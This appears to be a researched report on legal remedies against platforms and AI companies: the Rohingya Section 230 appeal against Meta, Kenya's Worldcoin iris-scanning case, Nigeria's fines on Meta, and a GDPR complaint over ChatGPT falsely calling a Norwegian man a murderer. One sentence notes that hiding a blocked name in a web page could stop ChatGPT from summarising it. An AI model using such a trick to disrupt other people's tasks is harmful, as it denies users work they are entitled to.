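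The argument failed at the second step. The United States had a clear interest in protecting online services, and the court looked for an equally concrete interest in Myanmar's law. The refugees' expert admitted finding no Myanmar case about a social media company, and Myanmar had never codified its law on civil wrongs. He cited two statutes, one on electronic signatures and data storage and the other on threats, defamation and similar abuse over telecommunications networks, but neither dealt with platforms as publishers. The court accepted that Myanmar had a real interest in protecting its people from attacks and misinformation on Facebook, but held that this interest was not clear enough in its law.

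This reasoning is especially hard on claimants from countries with few lawyers and weak courts. Those courts are unlikely to have decided a case about a recommender system, so claimants who sue in California lack the precedent they need. Claimants from a country with a detailed platform law might do better at this step.

Even that might not be enough, because Nelson wrote in a separate opinion that federal law always overrides a state's rules on choosing foreign law, so Section 230 would apply regardless of Myanmar's law. The full panel left this constitutional question open. internetcases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument* concludes that the decision closes the foreign-law route for now, but that later claimants could try it again.

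### The English-only reporting tool

The refugees may have lost their most promising argument because their lawyers said too little about it. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit held in *Doe 1 v. Twitter* that Section 230 does not bar a claim that a platform's reporting tool was defective. A company can fix such a tool without monitoring what people post, so the claim does not treat the company as a publisher. A reporting tool that many users in Myanmar could not read looks like a good example of a defective one.

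The court held in a footnote to its April 2026 opinion that the refugees had given up this argument, because they mentioned the English-only tool once in their opening brief and did not explain in their reply how Section 230 affected it. Lawyers normally file both briefs before the hearing, which took place in December 2024, so the refugees' lawyers probably wrote them at least eight months before the Twitter decision showed how useful the argument could be.

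Other claimants can still use this argument. The Supreme Court's docket in *No. 25-949* (2026) shows that the court refused in May 2026 to review the Twitter decision. On 3 November, in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), three other judges let a woman who says she was a victim of sex trafficking continue with a claim that Meta gave people no adequate way to report trafficking. Meta cited the Rohingya decision in its defence, but the judges said it did not help Meta because the refugees had forfeited the point.

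The woman's other claims failed, including one about Instagram's recommendations. The decision is not a binding precedent, and the trial court still has to decide whether California law recognises her claim about reporting. A Rohingya claimant would also have to show that a Burmese tool would have led Meta to remove particular posts, and that removing them would have prevented the claimant's injuries.

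A claim that survives the first challenge may now reach discovery sooner. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on 10 August, the Ninth Circuit refused to hear an early appeal by Meta over Section 230. Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, criticises the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), arguing that services of every size will have to go through long and costly lawsuits before they can get them dismissed. This delay helps a poor claimant with a contingency-fee lawyer, because a company facing discovery has more reason to settle.

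### The judges' doubts and Goldman's answer

All three judges who ruled against the refugees believe their court has stretched Section 230 too far. A panel of three cannot overturn the court's earlier decisions, so the judges asked for the issue to be reheard "en banc", which in the Ninth Circuit means by 11 judges, who can overturn those decisions.

Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would apply "publisher" only to traditional activities such as deciding whether to print, withdraw or alter something. She thinks a recommendation carries its own message, which comes from the company, not the person who wrote the post. She relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court described platforms' decisions about how to arrange posts as "expressive choices". A federal appeals court in Philadelphia drew the same conclusion in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about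 a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a choking challenge after TikTok recommended videos of it to her. If precedent did not bind her, Berzon would hold that Section 230 does not bar the refugees' claims.

Nelson agrees that personalised recommendations should fall outside Section 230 but considers this the wrong case for changing the rule. He describes the 2009 algorithm as primitive and says it did not adapt to individual users. Berzon disputes this, because the complaint also alleges that Facebook recommended content based on people's interests. Nelson suspects that the refugees would lose even without Section 230, because he doubts that California law counts a social network as a "product".

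Goldman rejects the distinction that both opinions depend on. He argues that publishers have always promoted some material over other material, and that every decision to publish something already gives it more attention than what was left out. He believes Section 230 would protect little beyond file storage if promotion did not count as publishing. He also points out that *Moody* concerned the constitutional right to free speech and never mentioned the statute.

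He has the stronger argument about what publishers traditionally do, because an editor who puts a story on the front page is recommending it. But a newspaper can be sued over what it puts on its front page, even if a reader wrote it, and Congress passed Section 230 to remove that risk for online services. The history of editing cannot show whether Congress also meant to remove it when a company's own software picks a post and pushes it to millions of people who did not ask for it.

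### The petition for rehearing

The refugees' lawyers asked in May 2026 for a rehearing en banc, by a larger panel of the court's judges. Meta opposed the request the next month, arguing that the court did not need to reconsider its interpretation, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. The court does not appear to have published a decision on the petition as of early December. The judges in the November trafficking case cited the April ruling without indicating that a rehearing had been granted, which suggests that none had been by then.

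The result of a rehearing would depend partly on which judges sat, since the court chooses most of the 11 by lot. Part of the Appeal's *What's the future of the Communications Decency Act in the 9th Circuit?* reviews each judge's record. Judge Collins has written that the court's broad reading has met "substantial criticism". Judge Forrest, who wrote the Twitter opinion, seems reluctant to impose any duty that would make platforms monitor posts.

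Winning on Section 230 would not by itself revive the lawsuit because, as Goldman notes, the ruling on the time limit still stands. The larger bench could also reconsider that ruling because, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026), it takes over the whole case. The refugees would have to win on both issues before they could request any documents from Meta.

### Harmful text that the company's own model writes

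Section 230 is less certain to protect a chatbot company, because it covers only information that somebody else provided. If a chatbot asked about a village in Myanmar falsely says that a named shopkeeper is planning an attack, no user wrote that statement. The statute treats anyone even partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it, and the company that trained and runs the model seems to fit that description. The comparison to a blank text box, which helped Meta, fits a chatbot poorly because the chatbot writes the text itself.

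The company could still argue that the user asked for the accusation, or that the chatbot repeated a claim from a website. An AI summary that closely follows one source is much more like an ordinary recommendation than a chatbot's accusation of an invented crime is. Courts would probably have to look at who contributed the unlawful part of the output, as the third part of the Ninth Circuit's test already requires.

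A claimant who gets past Section 230 must still win under ordinary law. The radio host who sued OpenAI in Georgia lost partly because he could not prove fault or damage. The shopkeeper might have stronger evidence of damage if his neighbours believed the chatbot and attacked him, but he would need to find them, persuade them to testify and sue within the time limit.

### When an American court can send claimants home

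An American court can also dismiss a case because a court in another country would be a better place to hear it, under a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*. The judge asks whether the other court is available and adequate, then considers where the witnesses and documents are and which country has more at stake. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), which arose from a plane crash in Scotland, the Supreme Court held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than a local claimant's. It also held that if the other country's law is less favourable to the claimant, that is not normally a reason to keep the case in the United States.

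Meta did not rely on this doctrine when it asked the court to dismiss the refugees' case. It argued that they had sued too late, that Section 230 protected it and that their claims failed on the merits. Meta would have found it very hard to present Myanmar as an adequate alternative, because Myanmar's own forces had driven the refugees out. Meta's forum clause also names California. A chatbot company whose terms name a California court would have similar trouble arguing that the court is an inconvenient place for a foreign user's case. But the terms may not cover a person like the shopkeeper, who never had an account.

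When American judges dismiss a case so that it can be heard in the claimant's home country, they often first require the company to accept the foreign court's jurisdiction and agree not to use the time that has passed as a defence. For a claimant in Kenya, that promise could replace years of argument about jurisdiction. A dismissal under Section 230 comes with no such promise. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit used the statute to uphold the dismissal of a Canadian news site's claim over its cancelled Facebook account, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*.

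### American claims that have produced money

Young Americans have had more success suing Meta. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million to a woman who said that addiction to social media had caused her depression, anxiety and distorted body image. Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reported that the jury recommended another $3 million as punishment. Her claim was about what the service did to her as a user, whereas the refugees' claim is harder to separate from other people's posts because it was about what strangers did after reading them.

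Meta's August 2026 settlement with American states also seems to offer little to people abroad, since the states represent their own residents. A Rohingya teenager in Bangladesh who uses the same app would benefit only if Meta chose to apply the settlement's new limits for minors in other countries.

### The complaint under the OECD Guidelines

Refugees in the Bangladeshi camps tried a complaint process that did not involve a court. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes guidelines on how multinational companies should behave. Each participating government runs a National Contact Point, an office that receives complaints about companies and can offer mediation. Complainants do not need to live in that country. They also do not have to prove legal liability, so they avoid the statute that stopped the lawsuit.

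Rohingya youth groups had first asked Meta to pay for a $1 million education project in the camps at Cox's Bazar. Meta refused in February 2021, saying it did not directly engage in philanthropy. The groups then complained under the OECD Guidelines, and in September 2022 Amnesty International reported that the US contact point was still considering the case. That office cannot order a company to pay or even to attend mediation. Meta and the groups do not appear to have reached an agreement.

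## Complaining to a data-protection authority: iris scanning in Kenya

Someone who cannot afford a lawsuit can complain to a data-protection authority, which has its own investigators and can order a company to stop using people's data. Kenya's authority, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), has existed only since 2020. One of its first large cases concerned Worldcoin, a project that gave people cryptocurrency in exchange for iris scans. The companies that ran it were registered in the United States, Germany, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands.

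The ODPC says the project has deleted its Kenyan biometric data. The deletion took a court order as well as the regulator's efforts, and the court awarded no money to the people scanned.

### What the Orb recorded and what people agreed to

Worldcoin, now called World, aims to distinguish people from bots and to stop anyone signing up twice. Its scanner, a metal sphere called the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises, the coloured rings around the pupils. A neural network finds the iris in the picture, and mathematical filters turn its texture into a string of ones and zeros called an iris code. The software counts how many digits differ between the new code and each stored one. Two codes from the same eye rarely match exactly, but they differ in far fewer digits than codes from different eyes.

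The iris codes contain no names, but the system works only because each code identifies one person among millions. If the codes leak, people cannot change their irises the way they would change a password. TechMoran's *Kenya Confirms Deletion of Worldcoin Biometric Data* (2026) nevertheless describes the codes as anonymous.

The main company, Tools for Humanity, is based in San Francisco and has a German subsidiary. In Kenya it relied on local marketing firms, whose agents signed people up in shopping malls and at public events. According to the regulator's figures in the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), each new user received 25 tokens worth about 7,000 Kenyan shillings, or $45. Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion* reports that thousands of people went to a Nairobi conference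 centre in 2023 for the money.

A government investigation found that some staff installed the app on people's phones, accepted the terms for them and scanned their eyes without properly explaining why. The companies also used one form to get consent for several purposes, including comparing iris codes, training AI models on iris images and training staff, so people could not agree to the scan but refuse the other uses.

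The agents may not have known what happened to the images either. One marketing firm, Sense Marketing, told a court it had understood that the Orb deleted every scan after checking it. But Tools for Humanity's chief legal officer had written that the Worldcoin Foundation, the Cayman Islands company, held face and iris images in Italy or South Africa and iris codes in the United States. An agent could therefore have given a wrong answer in good faith to a person who asked about her picture.

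### The regulator's letters and the government's suspension

ODPC discovered the scanning in March 2022. That June it told Tools for Humanity to restrict its use of Kenyans' data until 60 days had passed or the company had shown a lawful basis for it, whichever came later. The company replied that it had stopped Orb sign-ups. On 14 September its lawyers wrote that it would go ahead and process sensitive data despite the directive. The next day, ODPC registered the company's German subsidiary as a data controller, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data.

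ODPC registered the American company too, in April 2023. On 30 May it told both companies to stop collecting sensitive data immediately, but people were still queuing to sign up in the summer. The government suspended the project on 2 August, and ODPC cancelled the two registrations a month later.

The ODPC also asked Kenya's High Court to order the companies to preserve the data during its investigation. Justice Kanyi Kimondo granted the order in January 2024, but he accused the regulator of "laxity" in *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation (Worldcoin)* (2024). He said it had registered the company without proper checks and cancelled the registration only when the data was beyond its reach.

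The dates support him. A regulator with few staff may need months to understand a new technology, but this one did not need technical expertise to see that a company had just refused to follow its directive. The letters also had little effect until the rest of the government became involved.

In June 2024 Tools for Humanity announced that it would resume work in Kenya because the Director of Public Prosecutions had closed the criminal case. A separate lawsuit was still pending.

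### What the High Court decided

The Katiba Institute, which is also suing Meta over the Ethiopian posts, brought the lawsuit in August 2023 with the Law Society of Kenya and three other organisations. They asked for judicial review, in which a court examines whether an action was lawful. Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled in their favour on 5 May 2025.

The companies argued that the organisations should have complained to the ODPC first. Aburili rejected this because the Data Protection Act allows complaints only from "data subjects", the individuals whose data is at issue. Since the organisations could not use the complaints process, they did not have to exhaust it before suing. A person whose eyes the Orb had scanned could have used that process, so she might have found it harder to go straight to court.

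The companies also objected that the organisations had not obtained permission to serve them abroad. The organisations had served the companies' agents in Kenya, and the companies had hired a Nairobi law firm, filed evidence and argued the case before objecting. Aburili held that they had given up the objection by taking part. She added that a claimant may not need permission if a foreign company has an authorised agent in Kenya. An online chatbot company may not have one.

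According to the organisations, Worldcoin's privacy policy sent disputes to arbitration outside Kenya. Aburili did not treat this as an obstacle.

On the merits, Aburili found that the companies had:

- begun collecting sensitive data before they were validly registered
- failed to carry out the required data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to people before processing starts
- obtained consent that was neither free, specific nor informed
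- sent data abroad without showing that it would be protected
- used the Orb without the approval Kenya requires for communications equipment.

Aburili objected strongly to the payments, which she described as "luring desperate and poor Kenyans", and prohibited the companies from relying on consent induced by the cryptocurrency. She also based her decision on the vague explanations, the combined purposes and the agents who accepted terms for other people, so another court could still decide that a company may pay for data if it explains everything properly. Nation's *Worldcoin* interprets the judgment more broadly, as a rejection of "paid consent" in general.

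The judge ordered the companies to erase the biometric data within seven days, under the supervision of the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner. They may collect more only if they register, assess the risks properly and stop using tokens to obtain consent. She awarded no damages and made each side pay its own costs, so the organisations that won the case could not recover their legal costs.

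### Who checked the deletion

The seven days ended on 12 May 2025. The next month, ODPC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), an application for an international award, listed the regulator's supervision of the deletion as an achievement. That work may still have been going on. Nation reported that by November officials had travelled to Germany to oversee the deletion, and Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) dates the public notice confirming it to 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the judgment.

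A court also directed ODPC to confirm publicly, within seven days, that it had supervised the deletion. The direction probably came in ODPC's own case, where Kimondo's order to preserve the data conflicted with Aburili's order to erase it.

ODPC says it carried out a compliance audit before issuing the notice. Neither Nation nor Capital Business describes what the officials examined or says whether it included backups or copies held by contractors. The company had earlier placed the data in the United States, Italy and South Africa, and CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, specifies Amazon's servers in South Africa. Officials in Germany could have checked those systems remotely or relied on the company's records, but the records would be much weaker evidence.

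The Katiba Institute praised ODPC for "ensuring full compliance" with the orders. This is somewhat reassuring, because the institute had fought for the deletion and would have had reason to object if it doubted the result, but it does not say that it inspected the systems itself.

World has changed how it stores iris codes for all its users. The chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity says in Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator* that the company no longer keeps scanned irises in a database. It encrypts each code, splits it into three pieces and deletes the code from its own systems. A 2026 warning by Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, quotes a letter in which the company adds that users now hold their own biometric data and that it has published the Orb's hardware design.

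These would be system fixes, but Kenya probably deserves only part of the credit. The privacy officer was responding to a decision that Bavaria's authority issued in December 2024, five months before Aburili's judgment. It required a proper deletion procedure and the erasure of some earlier records (BayLDA, 2024). The company said it would appeal. Kenya's suspension had come first, but several European authorities were also investigating by then.

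### What deletion does to a trained model

Erasing the images gives people some important protections, because nobody can then leak the images, use them to train another model or make new iris codes from them. If the company also erases the iris codes, it cannot recognise those people when they next look into an Orb.

Erasing the images does not change a model the company has already trained on them. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, called weights, until the network gives good answers for the example images. The company can then run the model without the images. If images of Kenyan irises helped the network find irises more accurately, it stays just as accurate after the company deletes them.

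Worldcoin planned to train models on iris data. In May 2022 Tools for Humanity described the project's first phase to ODPC as a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase", and the consent form mentioned sending iris data to Germany and other countries to train neural networks. Aburili did not decide whether the companies had trained a model on Kenyan images, and her orders do not mention models. The companies could therefore comply fully with the orders and still keep any improvement to their models from data they had no right to collect.

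How much this matters to a person depends on the model. A network that finds the edge of an iris is unlikely to reveal anything about one individual's eye. But an image generator can sometimes reproduce a training photograph almost exactly, so it could still expose the person pictured after the company deleted the original.

Courts and regulators can order a company to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete some of its users' photographs and the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. A company can also retrain a model without the disputed data, which is the most reliable way to remove the data's influence but may be very expensive for a large model. Some developers reduce the cost by dividing the training data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that they need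 to retrain only one after a deletion, but they have to plan for this before training starts.

Other "unlearning" methods adjust the weights of a finished model to weaken what it learned from particular examples. They require less computation, but it is hard to prove that they have worked. A regulator would have to test the model, which requires more expertise than checking that files have been deleted.

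An order about models also requires evidence of what data was used to train them. This is a reason to preserve training records before erasing personal data, as the ODPC tried to do in 2023. Otherwise, a company that deletes the images may also destroy the best evidence of how it used them.

### An ordinary complaint to the commissioner

Most people who complain to ODPC do not have the support of five organisations and a High Court ruling, but the process is fairly easy to begin. The person affected or an authorised representative can file on ODPC's website, and the regulator must deal with the complaint within 90 days. ODPC mentions no filing fee in its description of the process. Complaints can concern any misuse of personal data. In Europe, for example, people have used similar procedures to challenge false statements that chatbots made about them.

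Companies cannot complain on their own behalf. CMS, an international law firm, describes a 2023 case in which a Nairobi law firm complained that others had shared its client's data. The ODPC dismissed the complaint partly because the supposed data subjects were companies, and the High Court confirmed that only natural persons can use the procedure.

By the end of May 2025, ODPC had received 7,611 complaints and counted 7,497 as resolved. It had issued only 247 formal determinations and settled another 52 complaints through negotiation, mediation or conciliation. ODPC does not explain how the other 7,200 or so were resolved. Some complainants may have got what they wanted after a phone call to the company, while others may have received nothing. *Kenya’s Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC’s 2025–2029 Strategy* (Gichana, 2025) gives a resolution rate of 96 per cent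 for an earlier period, but that figure does not show how complaints ended either.

Compensation is rare. By early 2026, ODPC had received 9,061 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders, about 2 per cent of the total, according to allAfrica's *ODPC Issues 184 Compensation Orders to Data Protection Complainants*. The sums can still help someone with a low income. In November 2025, ODPC ordered an internet company to pay one man 700,000 shillings for recording and using his data without consent, according to allAfrica's *Liquid Telecom Ordered to Pay Sh700,000 for Breaching Data Privacy Laws* (2025). That is 100 times what Worldcoin's users received for having their irises scanned.

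A recent judgment has put these awards in doubt. A patient at a clinic undressed for an ultrasound and then noticed a security camera pointing at the examination table. ODPC ordered the clinic to remove the camera and pay her 1.25 million shillings. *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the High Court cancelled the award on 12 November 2026 because ODPC had decided the complaint without a hearing. The order to remove the camera still stands.

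The judge also pointed out that the Data Protection Act gives people a right to compensation but does not expressly let the commissioner decide whether they suffered damage. That power comes from a 2021 regulation, and he left the question of whether the regulation is valid for another case. If a court strikes it down, complainants may have to sue for compensation after winning at ODPC, which would remove much of the advantage of a cheap complaint. The patient's case returns to ODPC on 21 January 2027, more than three years after she filed it.

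### Complaints against foreign companies

ODPC's published totals do not show how many complaints concern companies abroad. *ODPC Immaculate Kassait Exits After Six Years* (Wakoba, 2026) lists app-based lenders, healthcare providers, schools, and businesses that used people's photographs without permission. Some belong to foreign groups but have a company in Kenya. For instance, ODPC issued its first fine, in December 2022, to Oppo Kenya, part of a Chinese phone maker, for putting someone's photograph on Instagram.

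Lenders with no office in the country are much harder to act against. In ITWeb's *Foreign digital lenders give Kenya a conundrum* (2025), the commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, blames the lack of a clear global system for enforcing data-protection law. To shut down apps that break Kenyan rules, she has asked other governments for mutual legal assistance, in which one country's authorities act at another's request. Mwanaspoti's *Kenya to go after foreign data privacy violators* says her targets include multinationals that operate in Kenya but keep their data on servers elsewhere. Better-funded European authorities have also struggled to collect fines from companies abroad.

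The possible fine gives a large company little reason to cooperate. The law caps a company's fine at 5 million shillings (about $41,000) or 1 per cent of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. Oppo Kenya was fined the full 5 million. Worldcoin had more to lose from the suspension, because it could not recruit Kenyans without sending people and equipment into the country.

ODPC also began with fewer than ten employees, many borrowed from other agencies, and worked from offices lent by the communications regulator. It has since acquired its own headquarters and regional offices. But in allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026), Kassait says that limited technical capacity and reliance on foreign platforms still weaken Kenya in negotiations with global firms. She left office the month the article appeared. Her successor will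 face thousands of complaints a year, and ODPC's power to order compensation may not survive a legal challenge.

### Nigeria's fines against Meta

Nigeria has tried to protect all the users of a service at once, with penalties large enough to matter to Meta. In July 2024 its Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission fined the company $220 million, more than 5,000 times the amount Oppo Kenya had to pay. After a 38-month investigation into how WhatsApp collected and shared people's data, the commission concluded that Meta had denied Nigerians control over their information and treated them worse than users in comparable countries. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025 and added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation.

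The Nigeria Data Protection Commission imposed a separate penalty of $32.8 million on Meta in February 2025, mainly over targeted advertising, after a complaint from a privacy organisation. It also issued eight corrective orders, which Meta challenged in court, warning that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria. Meta objected particularly to having to seek approval before moving personal data out of the country. In October 2025, lawyers for both sides told the Federal High Court in Abuja that they were finalising a settlement.

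When a company like Meta threatens to leave a country, the regulator is in a difficult position because many small businesses find their customers on its services. Nigeria could take that risk more easily than most African countries because it has the continent's largest population, and Meta would lose tens of millions of users by leaving.

Both authorities' fines were payable to the state and included no payment to individual users. Sharing $220 million among 50 million people would have given each $4.40. The changes to the service could be worth more to users. The competition commission ordered Meta to stop sharing WhatsApp users' information with its other companies and with third parties until the users had freely agreed.

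Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Meta has done this. A user in Lagos who changes a new privacy setting cannot see whether her data still moves between WhatsApp and Facebook. Nigerian officials would need access to Meta's internal systems to find out, and most of those systems are abroad.

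## Getting a chatbot's false statements about a person corrected

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill a third and had received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but he does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, where ChatGPT said the killings happened.

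He wants OpenAI to correct ChatGPT and is not asking for money. The correction is hard to make because the model behind ChatGPT has no entry on him that an engineer could edit.

### The complaint and OpenAI's answer

noyb (2025), a digital rights organisation in Vienna, complained on his behalf to Norway's data-protection authority, Datatilsynet, on 20 March 2025. The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, which also applies in Norway. Under that article, organisations must keep the personal data they process accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. noyb asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the false output and "fine-tune" its model, meaning train it further, so that it gives accurate answers about Holmen. It also suggested a fine.

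OpenAI had sent Holmen a template reply when he complained to it himself. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, the company said it was still reviewing noyb's complaint, but that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT it had since improved by adding web search. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), web search stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusation. But noyb argues that the false data may remain in the model, and that the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as well as data it shows to users.

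Before ruling on accuracy, a regulator may have to decide whether an invented statement is personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT's story about Holmen would probably count as personal data under that test, because ChatGPT presented it as fact and gave his full name and home town.

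It is less clear whether the model itself contains personal data. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes how European regulators disagree. The Hamburg and Danish authorities have argued that a model's weights do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, says companies must assess whether somebody could extract personal data from the model. If the weights do not store personal data, Holmen may be entitled to accurate answers but not to a change in the weights.

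### How the case reached Ireland

Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. OpenAI's base is in Dublin. noyb tried to keep the case in Norway by complaining only about OpenAI's American company. It argued that the Dublin office, which opened in September 2023, mostly employed sales and customer staff and had no real say over the model. It also accused Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) of offering companies "protection by inaction".

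The attempt failed, and by the end of June 2025 the DPC was the lead authority. noyb still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

An earlier complaint took the same path. In April 2024 noyb complained in Austria that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, only block it in answers to certain prompts. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian authority attempted conciliation and then decided that the case was not its alone to handle. A DPC complaints unit had the case by January 2025, but it was still pending 19 months after filing.

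The Data Protection Commission (DPC) received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45 per cent more than the year before, and concluded 208 cross-border complaints. That is a heavy workload, but another country's authority takes a legal risk if it acts alone. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over the launch of ChatGPT, and a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. PPC Land (2026) explains that the court found the Italian authority had no power to judge OpenAI, but did not clear the company of breaking the law. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine had been Europe's only final enforcement decision about ChatGPT's launch period.

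A complaint to a data-protection authority is cheap to file, but the people who have challenged ChatGPT this way have had expert help. Holmen has noyb's lawyers, and the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who complained in Poland in 2023 about invented details of his life, had a law firm working for free.

### Why nobody can find the false statement and change it

A bank's database might have one row for each customer. If a row wrongly records a default, a clerk can find and change it, and every later report will use the new entry.

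A language model stores what it learns in numbers called weights, rather than in rows like a database. To build one, a company collects a huge amount of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Software repeatedly predicts the next token and adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. Each passage affects a great many weights, which also reflect a great many other passages. When a user asks a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce a different answer the next day.

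The model can therefore produce a false murder accusation against Holmen even if none of the documents it was trained on contained one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this happens with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn what a birthday looks like from millions of examples, but those examples do not help it work out a particular person's birthday. When the researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

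They also proved a lower limit on such errors. The share of false statements a model generates is at least about twice the share of statements it would misjudge if asked whether they were true, minus two terms that are small for facts like birthdays, where each right date has 364 wrong alternatives. This implies that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Companies could then train it to admit uncertainty, but most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better.

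This problem is worst for people who rarely appear online. Staufer tested 15 models on facts about 200 people and found that the models had memorised more about those with a larger web presence. Models can learn a prime minister's biography because it appears so often, but a private person's may appear once or not at all.

Some of what ChatGPT wrote about Holmen was right, and outsiders cannot tell where those correct details came from. noyb conceded to the BBC that Holmen's other searches that day might have influenced the answer. One of them, for his brother, had produced several different stories, all wrong.

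The law is poorly suited to correcting a chatbot's false statements about a person. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 paper on regulating false AI output, points out that the GDPR's right to rectification assumes an error that someone can trace and locate. OpenAI says it cannot trace most of the personal data in its training text. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint from someone in the Netherlands who wanted a copy of any personal data OpenAI had used for training. OpenAI replied that its training data was not indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would miss other mentions of the person. It searched for the complainant's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training.

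The complainant had told OpenAI that they were still dissatisfied, but did not reply when the DPC asked whether to take further action. The DPC treated the complaint as resolved and closed it in May 2025, 19 months after the person filed it.

### What OpenAI could change

OpenAI could respond to a complaint like Holmen's in at least five ways:

| Correction | What it fixes | What it misses | Cost to the operator |
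|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a name in the output | The chatbot stops printing the name | The model stays the same, and the block also affects namesakes | Very low |
| Adding web search | The model can use current pages about the person | People with little online, false web pages, answers given without a search | An extra search for many questions |
| Editing the weights | One specific wrong answer | Different inventions about the same person | Low for each edit, plus repeated testing |
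| Unlearning | The influence of chosen training texts, at least partly | Statements that came from no particular text | Less than retraining |
| Retraining without chosen texts | The whole influence of those texts | Anything the new model invents | Millions of dollars for a large model |

Web search stopped the accusation against Holmen and helped every other user whom the web describes accurately. It may do little for someone the web barely mentions, and it can introduce new errors, as Wolf River Electric alleges in its claim over a Google AI summary.

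Retraining also has limits. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that it works only on identifiable items in the training data and does not guarantee what the new model will write. If OpenAI removed the few accurate pages that mention Holmen, the next model would have less information about him and might invent more. Retraining a model over one complaint would also be disproportionate, since *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the energy cost alone at up to several million dollars. Companies train new models regularly, so filtering someone's data out of the next one is much cheaper, but the person has to wait for that model.

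Training models to respond "I don't know" when they lack the information would probably help more people than any of these corrections, including people who never find out what a chatbot wrote about them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reported significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5, the company's main model that year, but described the problem as stubbornly hard to solve fully.

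### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They found that it also could not write Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber or Guido Scorza. Hood, an Australian mayor, and Turley, an American law professor, had both complained publicly that ChatGPT invented serious accusations against them. OpenAI soon unblocked David Mayer's name, saying one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

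A filter that matches only the name David Faber cannot distinguish between the people who share it. A teacher who asked ChatGPT to sort a class list that included a David Faber would have got an error halfway through. An employer who used it to summarise job applications might have lost a David Faber's application. The namesake had made no complaint, received no notice and would probably never learn why it happened. Other people could also stop ChatGPT from summarising a web page by hiding one of the blocked names in it.

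Blocking the name "Arve Hjalmar Holmen" would affect few other people because the name is rare. For common names, OpenAI could use a second model to check each answer and block only those that link the name to the false accusation. This would avoid affecting most other people with the same name, but it would cost more to run and could miss an accusation that is worded differently.

### Whether edits and unlearning last

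Engineers edit a model by looking for the weights that most affect a particular answer and changing them so that the model gives a different one. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested whether such edits survive when someone later trains the model for another purpose. They compared 254 combinations of models, editing methods and further training, and found that the edits generally decayed substantially. In one test on Llama 2, a model from Meta, the success rate of 1,000 edits fell from 93 to 50 per cent. Some combinations lost almost nothing, and larger models tended to keep their edits better.

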